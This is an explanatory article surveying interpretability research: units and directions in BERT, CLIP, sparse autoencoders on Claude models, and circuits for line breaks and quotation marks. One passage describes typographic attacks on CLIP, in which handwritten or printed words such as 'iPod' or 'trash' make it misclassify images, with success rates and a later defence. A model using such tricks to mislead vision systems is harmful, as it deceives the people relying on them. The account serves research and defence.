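- The collections contain very different kinds of sentence, which BERT represents by different activation patterns. The top sentences in each collection therefore come from different regions of the space of activations.
- Similar sentences have similar activation patterns, so the top of almost any list will look coherent, as it probably did for Szegedy and colleagues' random directions.
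- People find patterns too readily. One judge found about three times as many per set as another.

A few unusual sentences made the problem worse. A question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten Quora sentences for 56 units. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a BERT unit, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of the pairs of unit and word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In about 1.6% of pairs, the trend had the same direction in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. So some units track something general, but most of the patterns in one collection don't carry over to the others. The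 experiment covered 25 units in one model, but it suggests checking units on more than one collection, which takes little work. Karpathy and colleagues, for example, could have tested the quotation cell they found using *War and Peace* on a different novel.

### Units for a photograph, a drawing and a name

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, learned by matching images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported units in CLIP's image-processing half that responded to the same subject in very different forms. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and an image of the word "spider". An older image network's unit for human faces barely responded to drawings or text.

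This resembles the human neuron that responded to Halle Berry in all three forms. CLIP's training plausibly explains this. A photograph of Spider-Man, a cartoon of him and a poster with his name on it are all likely to have "Spider-Man" in the caption, so a unit that responds to all three helps match pictures with captions.

Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense. They could not interpret the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be from 64% to 88%.

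They studied one unit for Donald Trump in more detail, sampling about 650 images across its full range of activation. A person sorted these into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. Over 90% of the images with the strongest activations, more than 30 standard deviations above zero, were related to Trump. Images that activated the unit less strongly included people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. This is better evidence than a list of top images, but the researchers warn that it shows the unit's precision, not its hit rate, because pictures of Trump that failed to activate the unit would be lost among the vast number of images near zero. They partly made up for this by searching the web for photographs of Trump and ten other people giving speeches, and Trump's activated the unit most.

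"Related to Trump" is also a broad category. The unit responded to his campaign hats and slogans as well as his face, and Goh and colleagues prefer to think of such units as topics. They found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but found one for the television series *Friends* that responded to her. Lisa Kudrow's picture had raised the same doubt about the human neuron, which might have been responding to the series rather than to Aniston herself.

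Most people whom CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, reports that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco unit. They suspected that the network stored the information as a direction or in some more complicated form.

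### The apple labelled "iPod"

If a unit responds to both a thing and its written name, a model can mistake the name for the thing. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows the best-known example, in which CLIP identified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and noted that it requires only pen and paper.

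Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks work by printing text eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The word "trash" changed the first choice of a classifier built on CLIP's units to the intended category, waste container, for 95.4% of the photographs. "Shark" changed it to great white shark for 62.2%, and dollar signs changed it to piggy bank for 36.4%. The text covered only 7% to 8% of the pixels.

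The researchers had found some of these words by looking at the units. One unit responded to piggy banks and also to words such as "price" and "cheap", so they predicted that dollar signs would make the classifier choose "piggy bank". The prediction was correct, which is evidence that the units affect CLIP's answers. But the test does not isolate the effect of a single unit, because printed words change the activations of many units at once and the researchers did not ablate the piggy-bank unit. They came closer to isolating single units in a test with emotions, where raising the activation of the main unit for an emotion while CLIP processed a blank image raised the score for the matching emotion word.

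CLIP may still have had information about the fruit when it made the apple error. This kind of test makes CLIP choose among the captions it is offered, and a caption that says only "iPod" fits the note quite well. These errors became much less common when people tried better-worded captions. Written labels were still a problem when *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) described a defence that requires no retraining and improved robustness by up to 19.6% on ImageNet pictures with misleading text.

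## Concepts as directions across many units, from 2022

CLIP could often recognise San Francisco although nobody found a San Francisco unit in it. In language models, many units also respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such units polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers have increasingly looked for concepts in directions rather than in single units. A direction is a weighted combination of units, like those Szegedy and colleagues drew at random in 2013.

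### Sentiment without a sentiment unit

One unit in Radford and colleagues' LSTM tracked the sentiment of a review. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that transformers also represent sentiment, but as a direction across many units.

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to this list, first the output of attention and then the output of a block of ordinary units called an MLP. The running total is called the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why we shouldn't expect a single number in the residual stream to stand for a concept. If we rotated the list and adjusted the weights that write to it and read from it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. As in AlexNet, there is more reason to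 expect concepts to line up with the units inside an MLP, because each unit separately applies a function such as a cutoff at zero.

To find the sentiment direction, the researchers used invented film reviews that differed only in a few positive or negative words. One of their five methods just subtracts averages:

direction = mean activations for positive adjectives − mean activations for negative adjectives

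The five methods gave similar directions in the small model GPT-2. The cosine similarities between these directions, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. None of the five directions had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

The researchers then ablated the direction in Pythia, another family of language models, by subtracting the part of the activations that lay along it. They tested this on real one-sentence film reviews that the intact model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would score 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

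Ablating the direction only at commas lowered performance by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model apparently stores a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation mark that ends it and uses that summary later.

A single direction can leave out much of the difference between how a model represents a positive text and its negative counterpart. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, in eight styles. They subtracted the activations for each negative text from those for its positive counterpart. The average difference over many events pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with typical cosine similarities above 0.95. For individual pairs, however, this shared direction typically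 accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

Averages look cleaner because the peculiarities of individual texts cancel out. Some of what averaging removes must come from differences in wording, but part of it varied consistently with tone. When Du and colleagues added this part to a Llama model's activations, the output matched the intended tone better in 92.8% of blind comparisons and kept the requested sentiment in 98.7% of cases. The sentiment direction is therefore real and useful, but it is closer to an average of many ways of being positive than a complete account of them.

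### Three concepts in two units

Elhage and colleagues' superposition hypothesis is one possible explanation for why concepts don't each get their own unit. Under this hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A large layer could therefore represent a great many features, provided the network still works with some interference between them.

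They studied this in tiny networks that squeeze a list of features x into a smaller number of units h and then try to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, Wᵀ is the same table of weights with rows and columns swapped, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Take three features and two units, with no bias b, and space the directions evenly around a circle:

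- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−1/2, √3/2)
- C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

To read out a feature, the network multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is active, the readout for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the readout for B is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readouts for A, B, C | After the cutoff at zero |
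|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1/2, −1/2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one active. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, it recovers nothing because their directions cancel out.

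Neither unit stands for one concept. Unit 2 rises for B and falls for C. Unit 1 is highest for A, so anyone who looked only at its top examples would call it an A unit, but B and C change its value too. Unit 1 partly matches A only because of how we happened to draw the directions. If we turn all three by 45 degrees, unit 1's value becomes 0.71 for A, −0.97 for B and 0.26 for C. The readouts stay the same because they depend only on the angles between the directions.

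The benefit of this arrangement depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the others. The alternative is to give A and B a unit each and ignore C. Its squared error is 1 whenever C is active, or p on average. The overlapping arrangement has an error of 1/2 when exactly two features are active and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

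| How often each feature is active | Error with C ignored | Error with overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0165 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.56 |

Overlapping reduces the error about 66-fold for rare features, but for features that are active half the time, overlapping is slightly worse than dropping a feature. Most concepts in language are rare, because few passages mention any particular person, city or piece of music.

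Trained networks showed the same trade-off. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two units to store five features of varying importance. When all five were usually active, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. Networks without the cutoff at zero never stored more features than they had units.

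This shows that superposition can happen, but the researchers called it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks. Polysemantic units aren't proof of superposition either. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on-off unit and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the unit responds to only one kind, the network predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among the other three, for an average error of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit responds to two kinds, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic unit gives the lower error even though no directions overlap.

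### Sparse autoencoders

The sentiment researchers knew which concept they wanted. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without a list of concepts, much as Olshausen and Field's procedure had found edges, but it works on a network's activations instead of patches of photographs. For activations x, it calculates

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

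Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current activations. The loss again combines a reconstruction error with a penalty for using many features at once. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it normally has many more entries than the layer has units.

The three-concept example shows how the penalty can pick out the right directions. When B is active, the two units have activations of −0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder with B's direction in its dictionary needs one feature of strength 1. If the dictionary had only the units' own axes, in both the positive and negative directions, the autoencoder would need two features with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37.

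Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP units. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently pursued the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

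One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. AlexNet's butterfly unit, whose target was about as rare, had a precision of less than 2% at its best threshold. But Arabic script is easier to recognise than a butterfly, and the researchers chose the feature because it was easy to check.

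The hit rate was not as good. For example, the feature missed the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active. But no single unit closely matched either feature. The unit with the most similar activation responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part.

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the model used the feature. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held a feature at a high value while the model wrote, the text matched their interpretation of that feature. They also trained a second transformer from different random weights, and its dictionary contained an Arabic feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original feature.

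To judge typical features, one of the researchers scored 162 features and units without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activation, which avoids the usual problem with top-activating examples. A score above 8 meant "quite interpretable". The median was 12 for the features and 0 for the units, so the rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical unit.

The dictionary was incomplete, however. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction lost 21% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. With 131,072 features, the share lost fell to 5.5%.

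### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones were on other bridges and tourist attractions. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. CLIP's Spider-Man unit had also responded to both pictures and words, but the bridge feature was a direction across many units.

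*Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, a reader's notes on the work, describes steering as a procedure in which the investigator picks a feature, raises its value inside the autoencoder, and replaces the model's own activations with the altered reconstruction. The experiment with the bridge feature became known as "Golden Gate Claude", according to an index entry titled *scaling monosemanticity*. Templeton and colleagues report that features influence abstract behaviour in ways that match what activates them. As with the sentiment unit, steering does not show how much the model relies on a feature in ordinary use.

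Larger dictionaries brought diminishing returns. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were "dead", meaning that none of 10 million tokens activated them. In the largest, 65% were dead, leaving about 12 million in use. The reconstructions failed to explain up to 35% of the variation in the activations.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

The growing use of sparse autoencoders raised a question that Elman had faced in 1990, whether the same interpretable structure would appear without learning. Bricken and colleagues had shuffled their transformer's weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the dictionary's features responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

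In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the comparison on models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They had a language model write a description of each feature, then use that description to predict whether marked tokens in other passages would activate the feature. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Features from a control that replaced every token with fresh random noise scored close to chance.

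Part of the explanation is probably that a random network still turns the same token into a similar pattern each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "file". Such a feature is easy to describe, so it gets a high score. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, but not in random ones, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. The usual score does not detect this effect of training.

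Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial activations of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth, which allows only a fixed number of active features, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

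They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72.

The comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it sounds. The most successful version let its directions change, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in the smaller of the models tested, which has 2,304 numbers per token, typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the condition leaves plenty of room for learning. When the directions were completely fixed, the explained variation dropped from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for editing facts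 dropped from about 0.73 to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

Dictionaries also depend on choices unrelated to the model. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. They regard this as feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary describes the same things in finer detail, so the number of concepts an investigator finds depends partly on the dictionary's size. Korznikov and colleagues list several earlier studies that found dictionaries to be highly sensitive to their settings and random starting weights. The Arabic feature reappeared in a second model, but that doesn't guarantee that most features would.

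Part of the difficulty is that "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any property that people can understand, but that would exclude properties that a network represents and people don't understand. They tentatively preferred to define it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that methods trained with labels often outperform sparse autoencoders. Someone who already has labelled examples of positive and negative reviews can calculate a sentiment direction by subtracting the average activations for one group from those for the other, without training a dictionary of thousands of features. The main advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

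### The renewed case for single units

Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, argue that researchers gave up on single units too soon. Earlier comparisons had often examined the output of an MLP, after the layer had mixed its units together. Arora and colleagues examined the units' activations before this mixing, and used a more accurate method for estimating how much each unit contributed to an answer.

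Their main test, which Lakretz and colleagues had used on LSTMs, was subject-verb agreement in sentences like "the secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the MLP units of Llama 3.1 8B by their contribution, kept the top ones working and fixed every other unit at its average activation. About 200 units, counting a unit separately at each position in the sentence, were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. Fixing those 200 instead removed nearly all of the preference. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many features.

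This is good evidence that a few units account for most of the performance on this task. It does not show that each of them represents a concept, because a small set of polysemantic units could pass the same test. And 200 units is far more than the two number units in Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues examined what the units represented. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 units that contributed substantially. Using automatically written descriptions, they picked out 23 with clear meanings and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer, and the effects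 matched the groups' names.

One unit in the "say a capital" group could by itself switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. So individual units in a modern language model can still have a clear role. But the researchers chose the 23 units by hand, and more than 200 other contributing units have no equally clear explanation. They say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many units for a person to interpret easily, and that ADAG, their later system for grouping and describing units automatically, largely addresses this.

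Units are practical to work with because they are part of the model and involve no reconstruction error, but they can combine things that people would like to separate. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tested whether ablating units that two language models used for gender could remove a stereotype, such as expecting a nurse to be "she", without damaging the knowledge that a sister is "she". It could not do so reliably, because ablating the units most important for the stereotypes also made the models much worse at the factual cases. Some bias tests made the ablation look like an improvement because they did not check this knowledge.

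Another approach is to train models whose units are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models in which most weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections. After the researchers removed everything a simple task did not need, the remaining units often matched natural concepts. However, making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. According to the accompanying post of the same title, such models are so expensive to train and run that the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models directly.

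*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results but presents four lines of evidence that the pruning procedure yields unfaithful circuits. A pruned circuit may solve the task in a way people can follow, while the full model solves it differently.

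## How transformers track line length and quotation marks

Karpathy's LSTMs had one cell that tracked position in the line and another that tracked quotation marks. Researchers have since traced how transformers handle two closely related tasks, this time changing the activations and measuring the effect on the predictions.

### Attention in place of a running state

A recurrent network has to fit everything it will need later into its running state. A transformer has no such state, because attention lets each token draw on all the tokens up to that point, as *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) explains. The components that do this are attention heads. For the current token, a head calculates a list of numbers called a query (q), and for every token so far it calculates a key (k) and a value (v). It then takes a weighted average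 of the values:

weight of token j = exp(q·kⱼ) / (exp(q·k₁) + exp(q·k₂) + …)

output = weight₁v₁ + weight₂v₂ + …

The head therefore copies information mainly from tokens whose keys match the query, whether they are three tokens back or three hundred. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many updates it can make one after another. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) cites theoretical work on problems that this limit prevents transformers from solving, such as composing a long series of rearrangements, which is like following a row of cups through many swaps. Tracking line length mostly takes addition, and matching a quotation mark mostly takes looking up an earlier one, so neither task runs into this limit.

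### Counting characters along a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones so that each line held as many whole words as fit within a fixed width. The widths ranged from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the correct breaks with high probability.

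This task is harder than the LSTM's for two reasons. The LSTM read one character at a time, while Haiku reads tokens, which average about 4.5 characters and aren't labeled with their lengths. The LSTM could also learn the line width during training, because the lines of *War and Peace* always broke at around 70 characters, whereas Haiku has to infer the width from the earlier lines of each text.

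In the researchers' main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters, including its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should break the line.

To find out how Haiku represents the 42, the researchers averaged its early-layer residual stream activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, which lay along a twisting curve in those dimensions. The curve looked like a helix from some angles, and each position on it represents a character count.

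Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they also found ten dictionary features that divide the curve into overlapping stretches. For example, one was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Features for later positions covered wider stretches. The count is approximate, and classifiers that the researchers trained to read it from the activations had a typical error of about five characters.

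A weighted sum of the activations also explained 98.5% of the variation in the count. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model still uses a curve rather than a straight line. The first is that keeping 150 points on a straight line far enough apart to distinguish would require very large activations for the high counts. A curve that bends through several dimensions can separate neighbouring counts without such large activations.

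The second reason is that a curve makes it easier to compare the count with the width. An attention head compares a query with a key by multiplying them. If the count and width were plain numbers, the score would be their product, which says little about how close the end of the line is. Now suppose instead that each number is a point on a circle, with 2 degrees per character, and that the head turns the count forward by 10 degrees, or five characters. The score becomes

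cos(2° × (count + 5 − width))

which is highest when exactly five characters are left, whatever the width. The circle is a simplification of Haiku's curve, and the numbers are invented.

| Line width | Characters so far | Characters left | Product | Score on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 45 | 35 | 3,600 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 75 | 5 | 6,000 | 1.00 |

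Any threshold on the product low enough to detect the end of the 50-character line would trigger far too early on the 80-character line. The score on the circle doesn't have this problem.

Haiku's attention heads do something similar. The token for each line break carries information about the width of the line it ended, and certain heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for widths, at a small offset. When the end of the line is near, these "boundary heads" attend mostly to the earlier line break. The model uses several heads with different offsets because one alone would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, whereas their combined output distinguishes the two cases.

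### Whether the next word fits

To decide on a line break, the model needs both the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word. With eight characters left, "tin" would fit and "aluminum" would not. Gurnee and colleagues found that, near the end of the model, these two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular sets of directions. The model can therefore use a simple weighted sum to subtract the word's length from the number of characters left, and break the line if the result is negative.

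The researchers tested a flat boundary in only three of these dimensions on real text. The area under its curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They also found features that were active only when the likely next word would not fit on the line. In the aluminum example, the two main inputs to such a feature were a feature for the approaching line end and one for outputting "aluminum".

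Several heads together produce the count. Five heads in the first layer each roughly estimate it from the number of tokens since the last line break and an average length of about four characters per token, with a correction if recent tokens were unusually long or short. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of their outputs is curved. The five heads combined explain 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers explain 97%.

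### Changing the count

To check whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the curve's dimensions in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but hardly changed elsewhere.

They then replaced the count in the aluminum example with other counts:

new activations = old activations − average for 42 characters + average for c characters

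Making this replacement in only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters left and needed only two dimensions. These tests are more informative than holding a sentiment unit at an extreme value, because the new activations resemble ones the model produces in ordinary text. However, the replacements were all in a single prompt, while the ablations covered a whole dataset.

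The researchers noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally link one line break to the previous one, also respond to the characters "@@". In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. They inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. As expected, this disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 79% in the original. Of 180 other character pairs, most left the line break as the top prediction. The few that had a large effect were mostly code symbols such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line breaks tended to affect the prediction more.

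Gurnee and colleagues did not explain some parts of the process, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words of more than one token.

### The same curve in open models

Since Haiku's weights are private, other researchers have looked for the curve in publicly available models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families of model on text with 150-character lines. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of the line breaks, while the larger GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7%. T-Tech suspects that the training data explain the gap. The stronger models had a smooth curve, mostly in three dimensions instead of Haiku's six, and usually in somewhat later layers.

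These results are only correlations, and the curve's shape is weak evidence because averages that change smoothly from one position to the next tend to form arcs and loops under this kind of analysis anyway. In the stronger models, the curve also made one full turn about every 155 characters, which is close to the length of the test lines.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the missing intervention on Llama-3.1-8B, where they found a helix in three dimensions. Ablating those dimensions sharply increased the error in placing line breaks, while ablating three random dimensions had little effect.

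The researchers also tried to improve the helix. On average, the original model missed the correct place for a line break by 13.5 characters. They trained a small set of extra weights to bring the activations closer to an ideal helix, without training the model on line breaks, and the average error fell to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error barely fell, to 12.9. So the model needs the helix, but an imprecise helix was not the main cause of its mistakes, and the extra training must have helped in other ways too.

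Models also seem to compare a count with a target in tasks other than line breaking. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports that a larger Llama model uses the same arrangement to estimate how much remains before a goal, such as when it must write a sentence of exactly twelve words.

### A quotation circuit with nine connections

The work on quotation marks used the sparse models that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. This makes it harder for a model to spread a concept over many units.

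The models learned to predict Python code. In Python, a piece of text, called a string, can begin with a single or double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The researchers gave a model some code with an unclosed string and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two closing marks.

To find the parts responsible, they used a pruning program that removes as much of the model as possible while keeping the error on the task below a set level. "Removing" a part here means fixing it at its average activation. What remained was a circuit with 12 parts and 9 connections, which works in two steps:

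1. In the first MLP layer, one unit is positive for an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first unit's output as a key and the second's as a value. The key draws the head's attention to the opening mark, and the value tells the last token which kind of mark it was.

In another example with invented numbers, the opening mark has a match of 8 with the query and every other token has a match of 0. The values are +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else. With 20 other tokens, the opening mark gets a weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20), or 0.99, so the output is 0.99 for a double mark and −0.99 for a single one. With 250 other tokens, the output is still 0.92 or −0.92. The signal weakens as more tokens share the head's attention weight, but unlike the value in an LSTM cell, it doesn't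 fade with distance.

Gao and colleagues found that the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task. The model could still do the task when they fixed everything outside the circuit at average values, and its performance dropped severely when they ablated only the circuit.

They also obtained some evidence about ordinary transformers. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one (a model without the limit on weights), and trained translations between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation type from double to single in the sparse model and translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. This suggests that the dense model has a direction for the type of mark, although the two models are not independent, because the sparse model was trained to match the dense one.

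Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

### Counting brackets by averaging

The same models also had to close nested lists, with one bracket or two depending on the depth. This resembles the job of Karpathy's indentation cell. In the circuit that Gao and colleagues found, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, rather than counting brackets directly. A second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

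Because the model averages open brackets instead of counting them, it should treat a long nested list as flat: two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10. The researchers tested the unpruned model and found that it did this on long lists. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list made it treat the list as nested. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar shortcut.

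### How far to trust a pruned circuit

These predictions matter because Jacob Drori raised doubts about pruning in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. In one test, Drori used the pruning program to look for a circuit that followed a nonsense rule. Where a sentence called for "he" or "she", the circuit had to answer "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The program found a circuit with about 30 parts that was right over 95% of the time. The sensible version needed about 10 parts. No model would have learned the nonsense rule from its training text, so the pruning must have created the behaviour by choosing what to remove.

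Drori did not test the quotation circuit, used different models, and removed parts by setting them to zero, which may be less faithful than replacing them with averages. Ablating the quotation circuit also damaged something the full model could already do, which ablating a nonsense circuit could not. This shows that the circuit's parts matter, but not that each one does what its label describes. The evidence for the bracket circuit is better because the explanation predicted new mistakes.

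Not everything in a sparse model is this readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated individual weights, had a language model write a short rule for when each one mattered, and tested the rules on new text. The rule was reliable for about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models, compared with 0.4% in a small dense model.

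### Compared with the cells of 2015

| Quantity | LSTMs of 2015 | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the line | One cell with a value that declines along the line | A curve in three to six dimensions, built by several attention heads |
| Quotation marks | One cell that is on inside quotations | Two units and one attention head that find the opening mark and copy its type |
| Nesting | One cell with a value that rises with indentation | An average of open brackets, followed by a threshold |
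| Evidence | Text coloured by activation | Ablation, replaced activations and predicted mistakes |

Transformers also track all three quantities, which makes sense because any model that predicts text has to handle line breaks, quotations and brackets. The biggest change is in how line position is represented. The recurrent network used a single cell, while the transformer uses a curve that no single unit represents. A cell whose value declines along the line may be enough when every line has the same width. When the width varies, the model has to compare the current position with the width, and the curve makes that much easier.

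The change from LSTMs to transformers may not explain the whole difference. Karpathy and colleagues looked only at single cells, so they would have missed any curve in their LSTMs. Gurnee and colleagues looked at the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect single numbers to have a meaning. The quotation circuit has tidy units partly because Gao and colleagues trained the model in a way that favours them.

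The quotation tasks also differ. In ordinary prose with straight quotation marks, the same character opens and closes a quotation, so a network has to track whether the last mark was an opening or a closing one. In OpenAI's task, the opening mark shares a token with the bracket before it, as in `("`, and the closing mark shares one with the bracket after it. The model can therefore recognise an opening mark without using the earlier text. It also only has to choose between two closing marks, not decide when the string should end. If an earlier string in the same code used the other kind of mark, the circuit as described would mix the two signals, whereas an LSTM cell can overwrite the old value.

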